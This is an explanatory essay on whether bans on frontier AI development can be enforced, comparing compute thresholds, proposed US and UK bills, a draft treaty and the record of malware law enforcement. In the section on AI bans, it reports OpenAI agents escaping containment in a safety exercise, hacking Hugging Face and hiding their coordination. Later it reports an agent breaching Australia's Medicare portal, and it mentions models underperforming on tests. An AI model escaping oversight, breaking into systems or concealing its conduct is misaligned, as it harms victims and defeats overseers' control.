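# Enforcing Bans on Malware and Unauthorised AI Development: Can Secret Projects Be Detected and Stopped?

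## What it takes to enforce a ban

A ban on AI development is a law or international agreement that forbids building certain AI systems, usually the most capable ones. Lawmakers and campaign groups have proposed several. For instance, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026 would outlaw superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly all mental work). Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Enforcing a ban means finding out who is building what and stopping those who break the rule.

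The usual objection to a ban is that it would bind only people willing to obey it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993) argued that work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government feared them, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

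Criminals and intelligence agencies still make and spread malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without the owner's consent), even though many countries punish people for doing so. AI looks harder to police than nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme needs uranium and large plants, whereas computers and mathematics are everywhere and modern economies depend on them. A ban would therefore close the laboratories that answer to regulators and leave AI development to those that do not. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a recent version of this argument, in which prohibition pushes research into secrecy or towards less trustworthy states.

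If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues for a ban, concedes that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about better algorithms at home, and that an underground network might form to share results. But it argues that illegal research would go much more slowly. Supporters and critics of a ban therefore both expect some cheating, but they disagree about how much a cheat could get done before anyone noticed. That depends on what it physically takes to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

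### What a covert project needs

A covert project is AI development that a law or agreement forbids and that its operator hides. Its goal is to produce model weights, a very large file of numbers, through training. Computers run the model on a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change to improve the result, make the changes, and repeat with the next batch, often for months. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that developers prefer to keep the computers in one building because they must exchange updates constantly. Newer methods let separate sites exchange updates only occasionally, which makes inspection harder.

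Inference, which means using a finished model, can run on the same chips as training, so an inspector who sees a busy data centre cannot tell whether anyone inside is breaking a ban on training. Cutting the power stops a training run that is under way. But once the run ends, someone can copy the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on any suitable chips.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 8,000 American households use. Two published proposals would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Parshall estimates that a run of that size would occupy about 20,000 H100s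 for two years.

An evader could use fewer chips over a longer period, but only up to a point. Chips and methods improve, so a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one started later with better tools. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting would last about two years under a strict ban that slowed this progress, and about four and a half months at today's pace. Completing the same run in four and a half months would require more than 100,000 chips.

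Most proposals for a ban are in practice proposals to control chips. Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that regulators have significant leverage because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing from one very specific supply chain. Carlsmith also notes that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips, and that each improvement makes any computing that has escaped control more powerful. A limit on computing that is safe this year may therefore be too high next year.

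### The steps from rule to response

Someone has to define the offence, deny would-be offenders the inputs, detect violations, attribute them to a culprit, and respond.

A ban has to define what it prohibits in terms an inspector can measure. "Do not build superintelligence" is hard to apply before the model exists, so proposals often set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rule applies. The threshold can be a total for a training run, in FLOP, or a rate for a group of chips, in FLOP per second. The rate is easier to check because an inspector can count chips, while the total also depends on how long the chips ran and what they were running. Neither directly measures the harmful capabilities lawmakers want to prevent, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rule of the form "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture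 them.

Denying the inputs mainly means keeping chips away from anyone who has not accepted inspection. If that fails, inspectors have to detect violations, and even when they do, they may not know who is responsible. Suppose inspectors find a forbidden run in a rented data centre abroad. The blame could lie with the customer, the cloud company that owns the chips, or a government behind either of them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. They should notice a violation on their own premises or territory sooner than a foreign inspector would, so failing to report it counts against them. If the evidence is ambiguous, the inspector can ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty, though these steps become increasingly burdensome for everyone.

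The organisation that detects violations of a ban need not be the one that responds to them. In the nuclear case, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A state cannot escape this process by refusing an inspection, since other states can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

Detection involves two jobs, which Parshall names using terms from arms control. *Completeness* means that inspectors have accounted for all the chips that could train a forbidden model. *Correctness* means that the known chips do only what their owners declared. A country can satisfy one without the other. Cameras in every declared data centre can't show whether an undeclared warehouse holds more chips, and a complete register of chips can't show whether a registered site is running a forbidden job.

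Close monitoring of declared sites does not make up for poor detection of hidden ones because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a rational cheat takes the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If a system catches 95 percent of misuse at declared sites but finds only 20 percent of hidden sites, its effective detection rate is 20 percent, assuming the cheat does not use both routes.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three sub-problems, each with its own test of success:

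- *Preventing escape from the control regime* succeeds when no monitored facility violates the agreement. This is correctness under another name.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition* succeeds when all new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* succeeds when inspectors have found all existing chips above the threshold and brought them under monitoring.

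Complete enforcement has to cover both new and existing chips, but it helps to treat them separately. If no new chips leak out after an agreement begins, inspectors have to complete the search for hidden ones only once. The existing stock is large, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The rest are not necessarily hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other controls do, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

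Their analysis ends at detection. They leave open what should happen afterwards and how the United States and China would each verify that the other was policing its own companies properly.

### Private groups and states

Investigators looking for a training run that a company is hiding from its own government have very different tools from those looking for one that a government is hiding from the rest of the world, even though both runs may use identical chips.

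Police in a cooperating state can obtain warrants, demand company records and read electricity meters that they have reason to trust. Parshall notes that about 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use hourly or every 15 minutes, and that US law gives businesses less protection from searches than it gives households. Utilities already look for other kinds of hidden load. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's municipal utility gave them lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has sued over the practice. Sixteen H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, nearly seven times that threshold.

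Almost none of this helps when the state is the evader. It controls the police and the meter readings, and it can close its airspace to survey aircraft. Outsiders have satellites, intercepted communications and spies, plus any inspections they have negotiated. (Arms controllers use the term national technical means for satellites and other methods that need no permission from the other side.) Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. They also suggest monitoring power grids, but caution that a state might be able to power a large cluster without using the public grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW at the servers' full rating, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

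The cases can overlap, as when a government shelters a private group or declines to look for it. A foreign inspector investigating a company then faces the same obstacles as one investigating a state. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international restraint.

### When cheating pays

Detection can work without being perfect, because the prospect of being caught deters people. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) sets out a short calculation of how good detection has to be for arms control.

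Let obeying the rule be worth zero. An evader who gets away with cheating gains G. An evader whom inspectors catch loses the project and pays a penalty L. If P is the probability of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − P) × G − P × L

Cheating pays only if this is greater than zero, which is the same as saying that

P < G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, any detection rate above 50 percent deters a rational evader. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the rate only has to exceed 10 percent. Frontier AI may well be the opposite case, where the gain exceeds the penalty. If a state values a secret superintelligence at nine times the worst penalty that anyone could impose on it, the detection rate has to exceed 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. If the state values it at 99 times that penalty, the rate has to exceed 99 percent.

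Raising the penalty is less reliable than the formula suggests, because inspectors adjust their behaviour as well. Spengler, of the University of York, describes George Tsebelis's result that a higher penalty does not reduce crime when the rates of inspection and offending depend on each other. Avenhaus's example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport gives some idea why. The optimum frequency of checks there is the fare divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves that frequency. In the arms control version, Avenhaus shows that an inspector who announces a policy in advance, and whom the other side believes, can induce legal behaviour even when false alarms would otherwise undermine it.

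False alarms weaken the incentive to comply, so deterring cheating takes a higher probability of detection. If an honest party faces a false accusation with probability α and loses F as a result, its expected payoff from honesty is −αF instead of zero, and the probability of detection has to exceed (G + αF) / (G + L).

All these quantities are the evader's own estimates, which can be wrong. A group that overestimates its ability to outwit inspectors will cheat at detection rates that should have deterred it. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* also starts from what states believe, but hopefully argues that a state that understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would see no gain in rushing ahead and would help enforce the treaty. For that state, G would be negative and inspection would be unnecessary. But the state most likely to cheat is one that doesn't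 believe superintelligence would kill everyone, and its estimate of G would be enormous.

The calculation also assumes that catching an evader cancels the gain. If inspectors arrive after the run has finished and copies of the weights have spread, the evader keeps the gain G but also incurs the penalty L. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than P × L, so if the gain is nine times the penalty, even certain detection does not deter it.

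Speed matters as much as the detection rate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development, and counts a violation as caught only if the other country learns of it within a response window, while it can still act. The other country's response must also be credible, meaning that restarting its own development must be worth the extra risk. Fast detection also reduces what a violator can gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that if verification works in close to real time, a defector may have only hours to do something decisive.

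With Gan's illustrative payoffs, successful cheating is worth 0.7 more than cooperation and getting caught is worth 1.5 less, so deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. That is an easy target, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chances to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, over four times the most that either country would pay for in the example. The payoffs are assumptions, but for any gain G from successful cheating and loss L from getting caught, an attempt succeeds with probability L / (G + L) when detection is just high enough to deter. Heavier penalties therefore allow an inspectorate to deter cheating with less detection, but anyone who is not deterred is then more likely to succeed.

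The number of attempts matters too. If ten private groups try independently and inspectors catch each with 90 percent probability, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through. Societies tolerate such odds for malware because one more malicious program is rarely a catastrophe. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think a single success could be fatal, so they need to keep the number of capable groups small, which depends more on chip controls than on prison sentences.

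## What AI bans and licensing laws require

Lawmakers drafting an AI ban can forbid using more than a set amount of computing power, forbid building a system with certain abilities, or punish harm after a system causes it. Inspectors have to look for different evidence in each case.

Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 H100s for six months, and the finished model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. If the law sets a compute threshold, evidence builds up from the first week in chips, purchase records, electricity use and computer logs. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used can estimate the size of the run without understanding the model.

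If the law forbids the hacking ability instead, the inspector has little to test until training is well advanced. After that, the inspector needs access to the model, a test that experts accept, and some assurance that the model is not performing below its real ability, none of which a hidden project offers.

A law that prohibits causing harm relies on the victims to detect violations. When Sanders announced a ban in early September 2026, he cited an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Hugging Face could complain, and a court could assess the damage. But if critics of superintelligence are right, such a law would be no use against it, because there might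 be nobody left alive to prosecute.

The triggers that are easiest to observe tend to have the least to do with the danger. In an extreme case, a bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Anyone with a satellite photograph could help enforce it, but it would block data centres for streaming films as well as those for training superintelligence, and it would leave every existing chip running.

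### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban based on what a system can do with a temporary pause based on computing power.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban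 would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these traits. The ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, so it also applies to the leading laboratories' unreleased models, which are stronger than the ones they sell. The possession and funding offences give investigators more to look for. Someone who copies the weights of a forbidden model breaks the law without training anything, and a backer who does no technical work still leaves bank records. Criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer cannot escape them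 by saying that the ability emerged unexpectedly.

The pause would apply immediately to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Under this licensing system, inspectors could check whether a company had a charter and had filed its plans. A company that trained above the threshold with neither would be in breach, whatever its model could do.

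The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, because a domestic ban does not bind foreign governments. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted a British equivalent with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The government will not back it, though Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

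The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, does not mention human intelligence in its definition. A superintelligent system is one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No inspector could safely test for that directly, so most of the draft concerns three sorts of precursor:

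- *Resources* are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary would have to include computing among them.
- *Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The list starts with cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible, starting with automated AI research.

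The draft would require suppliers to monitor computing use, but that use alone would not be grounds for prosecution, and the draft sets no FLOP threshold. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one gets and, if known, its purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips for an offence, much as banks must report suspected money laundering.

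The main offence is to develop superintelligence, or help to develop it, intentionally or recklessly. A court would presume a substantial risk if someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill. An improvement is material if a relevant expert would consider it meaningful, which is a low bar. General improvements in a model also tend to make it better at hacking, and under the draft, ministers must deal with abilities that carry over in this way. Read literally, the draft could make a suspect of anyone who trains a noticeably better general-purpose model.

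Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if they carried on. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the weights, code, chips and backups, and would normally order their destruction. Hiding information from the authorities would carry at most two years in prison, which would do little to deter someone already risking a life sentence.

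ControlAI proposes unusually detailed inspection powers. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test models. They could also stop the developer from watching a test or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next one. Inspectors could not use these powers to enter a private home, even though a home could hold 16 H100s. Its electricity supply might need an upgrade to run them.

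The draft also encourages insiders to report violations. Within six months of the bill becoming law, ministers would have to create anonymous reporting channels, grant immunity to people who report in good faith after taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches, and make retaliation against them a crime. A separate scheme would encourage developers to report accidents and reduce the liability of anyone who informs on another offender before becoming a suspect. These provisions may be more useful than the supplier register for exposing a hidden project, because its staff know about it and its chip supplier may not.

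The offences bind the Crown, so the government could not lawfully run a secret project. They do not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom.

### A treaty with numbers in it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that starts from what inspectors can count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with the following rules:

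- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce dangerous abilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They also wanted to leave room for algorithms and data to improve before any treaty takes effect.

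The chip limit helps enforce the prohibition on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP quite well, but does little to enforce the approval requirement for runs above 10²² FLOP. At the rate Parshall assumes for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁴, slightly longer than the longest run Parshall thinks worth starting under a strict ban. The same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about nine days, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could carry out runs that need approval, and inspectors would have no routine way of noticing.

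Other proposals set much higher limits. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before deploying such a system, its developer would have to hand over whatever a federal testing programme asked for, including code and weights. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for deploying without complying as at least $1 million a day. The two proposals for a 10²⁷ limit allow training runs a thousand times larger than the treaty does.

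The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in two years at Parshall's rate. Its cost estimates use the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips in 2025, and they exclude buildings, cooling and electricity.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | H100s to reach it in two years | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: prohibited | 20 | $0.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders and Casar's bill: paused; EU AI Act: extra duties | 200 | $6 million |
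| 10²⁶ | S. 2938: federal testing; California's SB 53: reporting | 2,000 | $60 million |
| 10²⁷ | Two published proposals: prohibited | 20,000 | $600 million |

The hypothetical company with 2,000 H100s would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its six-month run. The treaty would forbid the run, the American bill would pause it, and European law would require a notification. S. 2938 and SB 53 would not apply.

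The threshold also determines which projects inspectors need to find. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷, they would need to find projects with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which few private groups could buy and hide, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ would require finding a rack or two of equipment that a moderately rich individual could afford. A low limit is safer if people obey it, but much harder to enforce. An agreement that set the limit at 10²⁴ and caught only large evaders might still slow frontier development a great deal, but its supporters should not claim that it prevents every run above the limit.

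### What developers already have to report

The AI laws in force in Europe and the United States require developers to disclose information, but none requires them to get permission before training a frontier model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

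California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the largest developers must also publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) says now have to register. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

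The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments such as September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. To carry out the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

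All these rules work best on companies that want to stay within the law. A covert project would not register, publish a framework or hire an auditor, and one with no sales would fall below New York's revenue threshold. Even when a company invites an auditor, the auditor checks only the facilities the company lists.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar gap, because they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who installs chips in an unlisted building is more likely than a safety researcher to know the building exists, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

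Even companies that identify themselves can be slow to tell the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

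This was a break-in by an AI agent, so it doesn't show how long a covert training project could last. But OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world and the victim was a national government, yet roughly three months passed before OpenAI reported the break-in, either because it noticed late or because it delayed the report. That is two-thirds of the length of the longest training run that Parshall thinks worth starting at today's pace. An inspectorate that depended on such reports could easily learn of a violation only after the model had been trained.

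Shorter deadlines might not have helped. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, mainly as death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor effects would probably not qualify. If it did, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to tell the Australian government.

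### Can anyone define superintelligence well enough to ban it?

Critics of a ban argue that the word is too vague to support a criminal offence. The magazine Reason argues that the American bill would, by its sponsors' own account, outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursor traits.

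The word "greatly" in "greatly accelerate" is harder to interpret. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

The definitions also differ from one another. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Scher and colleagues use a far more demanding standard, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Sobel's bill and his separate amendment differ too. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence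 as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system might meet the bill's definition without upsetting international stability.

A vague law can still be workable. Courts apply standards such as "reckless" and "reasonable" every day, and the British draft uses both. But courts apply them after the event, with witnesses and plenty of time, while an inspector deciding whether to stop a training run has neither. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids.

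Supporters can reply that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence precisely if it forbids something measurable that is needed to build it. Most American states, for example, make it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver was dangerous. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would work the same way. Inspectors would have to establish the size of the training run, but not what counts as intelligence.

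A FLOP limit is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it has to keep falling as algorithms improve, whereas alcohol affects drivers today much as it did fifty years ago. Someone therefore needs the power to lower the FLOP limit quickly. The treaty draft allows changes after the agreement takes effect and requires only a small number of governments to approve them. S. 2938 relies on Congress, which rarely acts as fast as algorithms improve. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

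Nobody knows where the limit should start, either. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, but the American pause and the European presumption would not apply to it. A numerical limit therefore replaces a disagreement about definitions with one about numbers. This is progress because negotiators can compromise on a number and inspectors can check it, but any number will forbid some harmless models and may permit a dangerous one.

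Developers will also adapt their work to whatever the rule counts. They might split one large run into several smaller ones, or start from an existing model and train it further. SB 53 addresses the second method by adding later training to the training total. Abilities gained by letting a finished model run for longer or giving it better tools are harder to deal with, because neither adds to that total.

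The reply also applies much better to the treaty than to the two bills. The American bill uses a FLOP threshold only for its temporary pause, and its permanent ban relies on precursor traits. The British draft uses computing to decide whom to monitor and leaves the offence to expert judgement. If the bills' sponsors want to rely on a measurable substitute, they will have to write it into the definition of the offence.

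Even the treaty can't rely on limits on computing alone, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Someone would have to decide which research does that, because counting FLOPs can't identify it.

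## How malware is banned and what enforcement has achieved

Lawmakers trying to ban malware struggled to define it long before anyone tried to define superintelligence. A network's owner and a thief can use the same program to find weak passwords. Most countries therefore punish people for what they do or intend to do with such a program, and few have tried to ban the code itself.

### What the statutes forbid

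The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001. *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (Council of Europe, 2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. Articles 2 to 5 cover breaking into a computer, intercepting data, damaging data and disrupting a system. Article 6 covers preparing for such attacks. Each party must make it an offence to produce, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those acts, if the person intends someone to use it that way. Possession with the same intent is also an offence, though a country may require the suspect to have held several such items.

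Under Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, a prosecutor has to prove that a program was designed or adapted primarily for crime and that the person intended it to be used that way. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) describes "primarily" as a compromise. The drafters considered covering only programs built exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected covering every program and letting intent alone decide. A country can opt out of most of Article 6 as long as it still bans the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes meant for hacking.

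The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation and people who knowingly send a program or command to damage one, but it does not make writing or owning malware a crime. A first offender can get ten years for sending the damaging program or command. To convict an author whose customers carry out the attacks, prosecutors have to use conspiracy or some other law. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, helped stop the 2017 outbreak of WannaCry, which was ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Two years later he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to a charge under a law against wiretapping equipment, both over banking malware he had written when he was younger.

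Britain went further with Section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act, which has been in force since 2008 and applies to any "article", including any program, whatever its designer intended. It creates three offences. The first is making or supplying an article while intending someone to use it for hacking. The second is supplying one while believing that such use is likely, and the third is obtaining one for such use or to pass it on. Each offence depends on the suspect's state of mind, the approach the Budapest drafters rejected. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

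Section 202c of the German criminal code, passed in 2007, comes closest to banning code. It covers programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, and security researchers feared that it outlawed their tools. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, gave up the project. The Federal Constitutional Court largely settled the matter in 2009. It held that a program's potential for misuse is not enough, and that the section applies only if someone wrote or altered the program to commit such crimes and that purpose shows outwardly, for example in how the seller advertises it.

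The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend a version of Article 6 to more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it will take effect once 40 states have become parties, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. Russia and China, which never joined the Budapest Convention, signed the new convention in Hanoi in October 2025. It still lets states refuse to extradite their own citizens.

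### Why security research needs an exemption

Companies pay testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. Antivirus firms keep huge collections of live malware, because they can't write a detector for something they have never seen. Both groups make, obtain and share what these laws cover.

Authorised security testers often use the same product as criminals. For five years running, the malware that the security firm Mandiant found most often in its investigations was a component of Cobalt Strike, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Cobalt Strike is a commercial package for these testers, and criminals use pirated copies. A ban on the code would have taken it away from the testers without removing the pirated copies.

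Article 6 therefore exempts anyone who makes or holds a program for a purpose other than crime, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer. National laws protect researchers less consistently. Section 3A has no research exemption, so British testers have relied on guidance under which prosecutors consider whether a tool is on general sale and has many legitimate users. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy, and private companies can still sue.

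An exemption for *authorised* testing also leaves out researchers who find a flaw in a system without asking permission to look. TechCentral.ie reports that security experts fear the UN convention's ban on unauthorised access could criminalise this kind of work. The convention allows states to narrow the offence. Azerbaijan has done so through a reservation, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, that limits the offence to people who breach security measures to obtain data or have some other dishonest or criminal intent.

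Because of this care, malware law is mostly enforced after an attack. To enforce it earlier, the police would have to find someone who has done nothing visible yet and prove what that person was planning.

### What police operations achieved

Even when police know who is behind an attack, they often can't arrest them. Many leading cybercriminals live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Police therefore spend much of their effort on machines they can reach, such as the rented servers from which criminals control infected computers.

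Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control, and its operators sold other criminals access to those computers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines in less than a year. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, and in April German police used them to send a file that removed Emotet from the victims' computers. But by mid-November the operators were infecting computers again, with help from TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived a takedown attempt in 2020.

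LockBit, for a time the most active ransomware group, rented its software to "affiliates" who carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The group had a new website up within a week. But the police had also taken its internal records, and in May they named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The FBI said in June that it held more than 7,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. The National Crime Agency counted 194 affiliates before the operation and 69 afterwards. Affiliates had good reason to leave, because the police now knew a lot about them.

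In May 2025 Microsoft and several police forces seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains belonging to Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found it on 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July the security firm Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity was almost back to its earlier level.

The largest of these efforts is Operation Endgame, in which European and North American police target tools that many gangs share. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes the operation's first action, in May 2024, as the largest ever against botnets. A second action in May 2025 took down more than 300 servers and led to arrest warrants for 20 people. In November 2025, police took down 1,025 servers, according to figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, reproduced in Dissent's *End of the game for cybercrime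 infrastructure* (2025).

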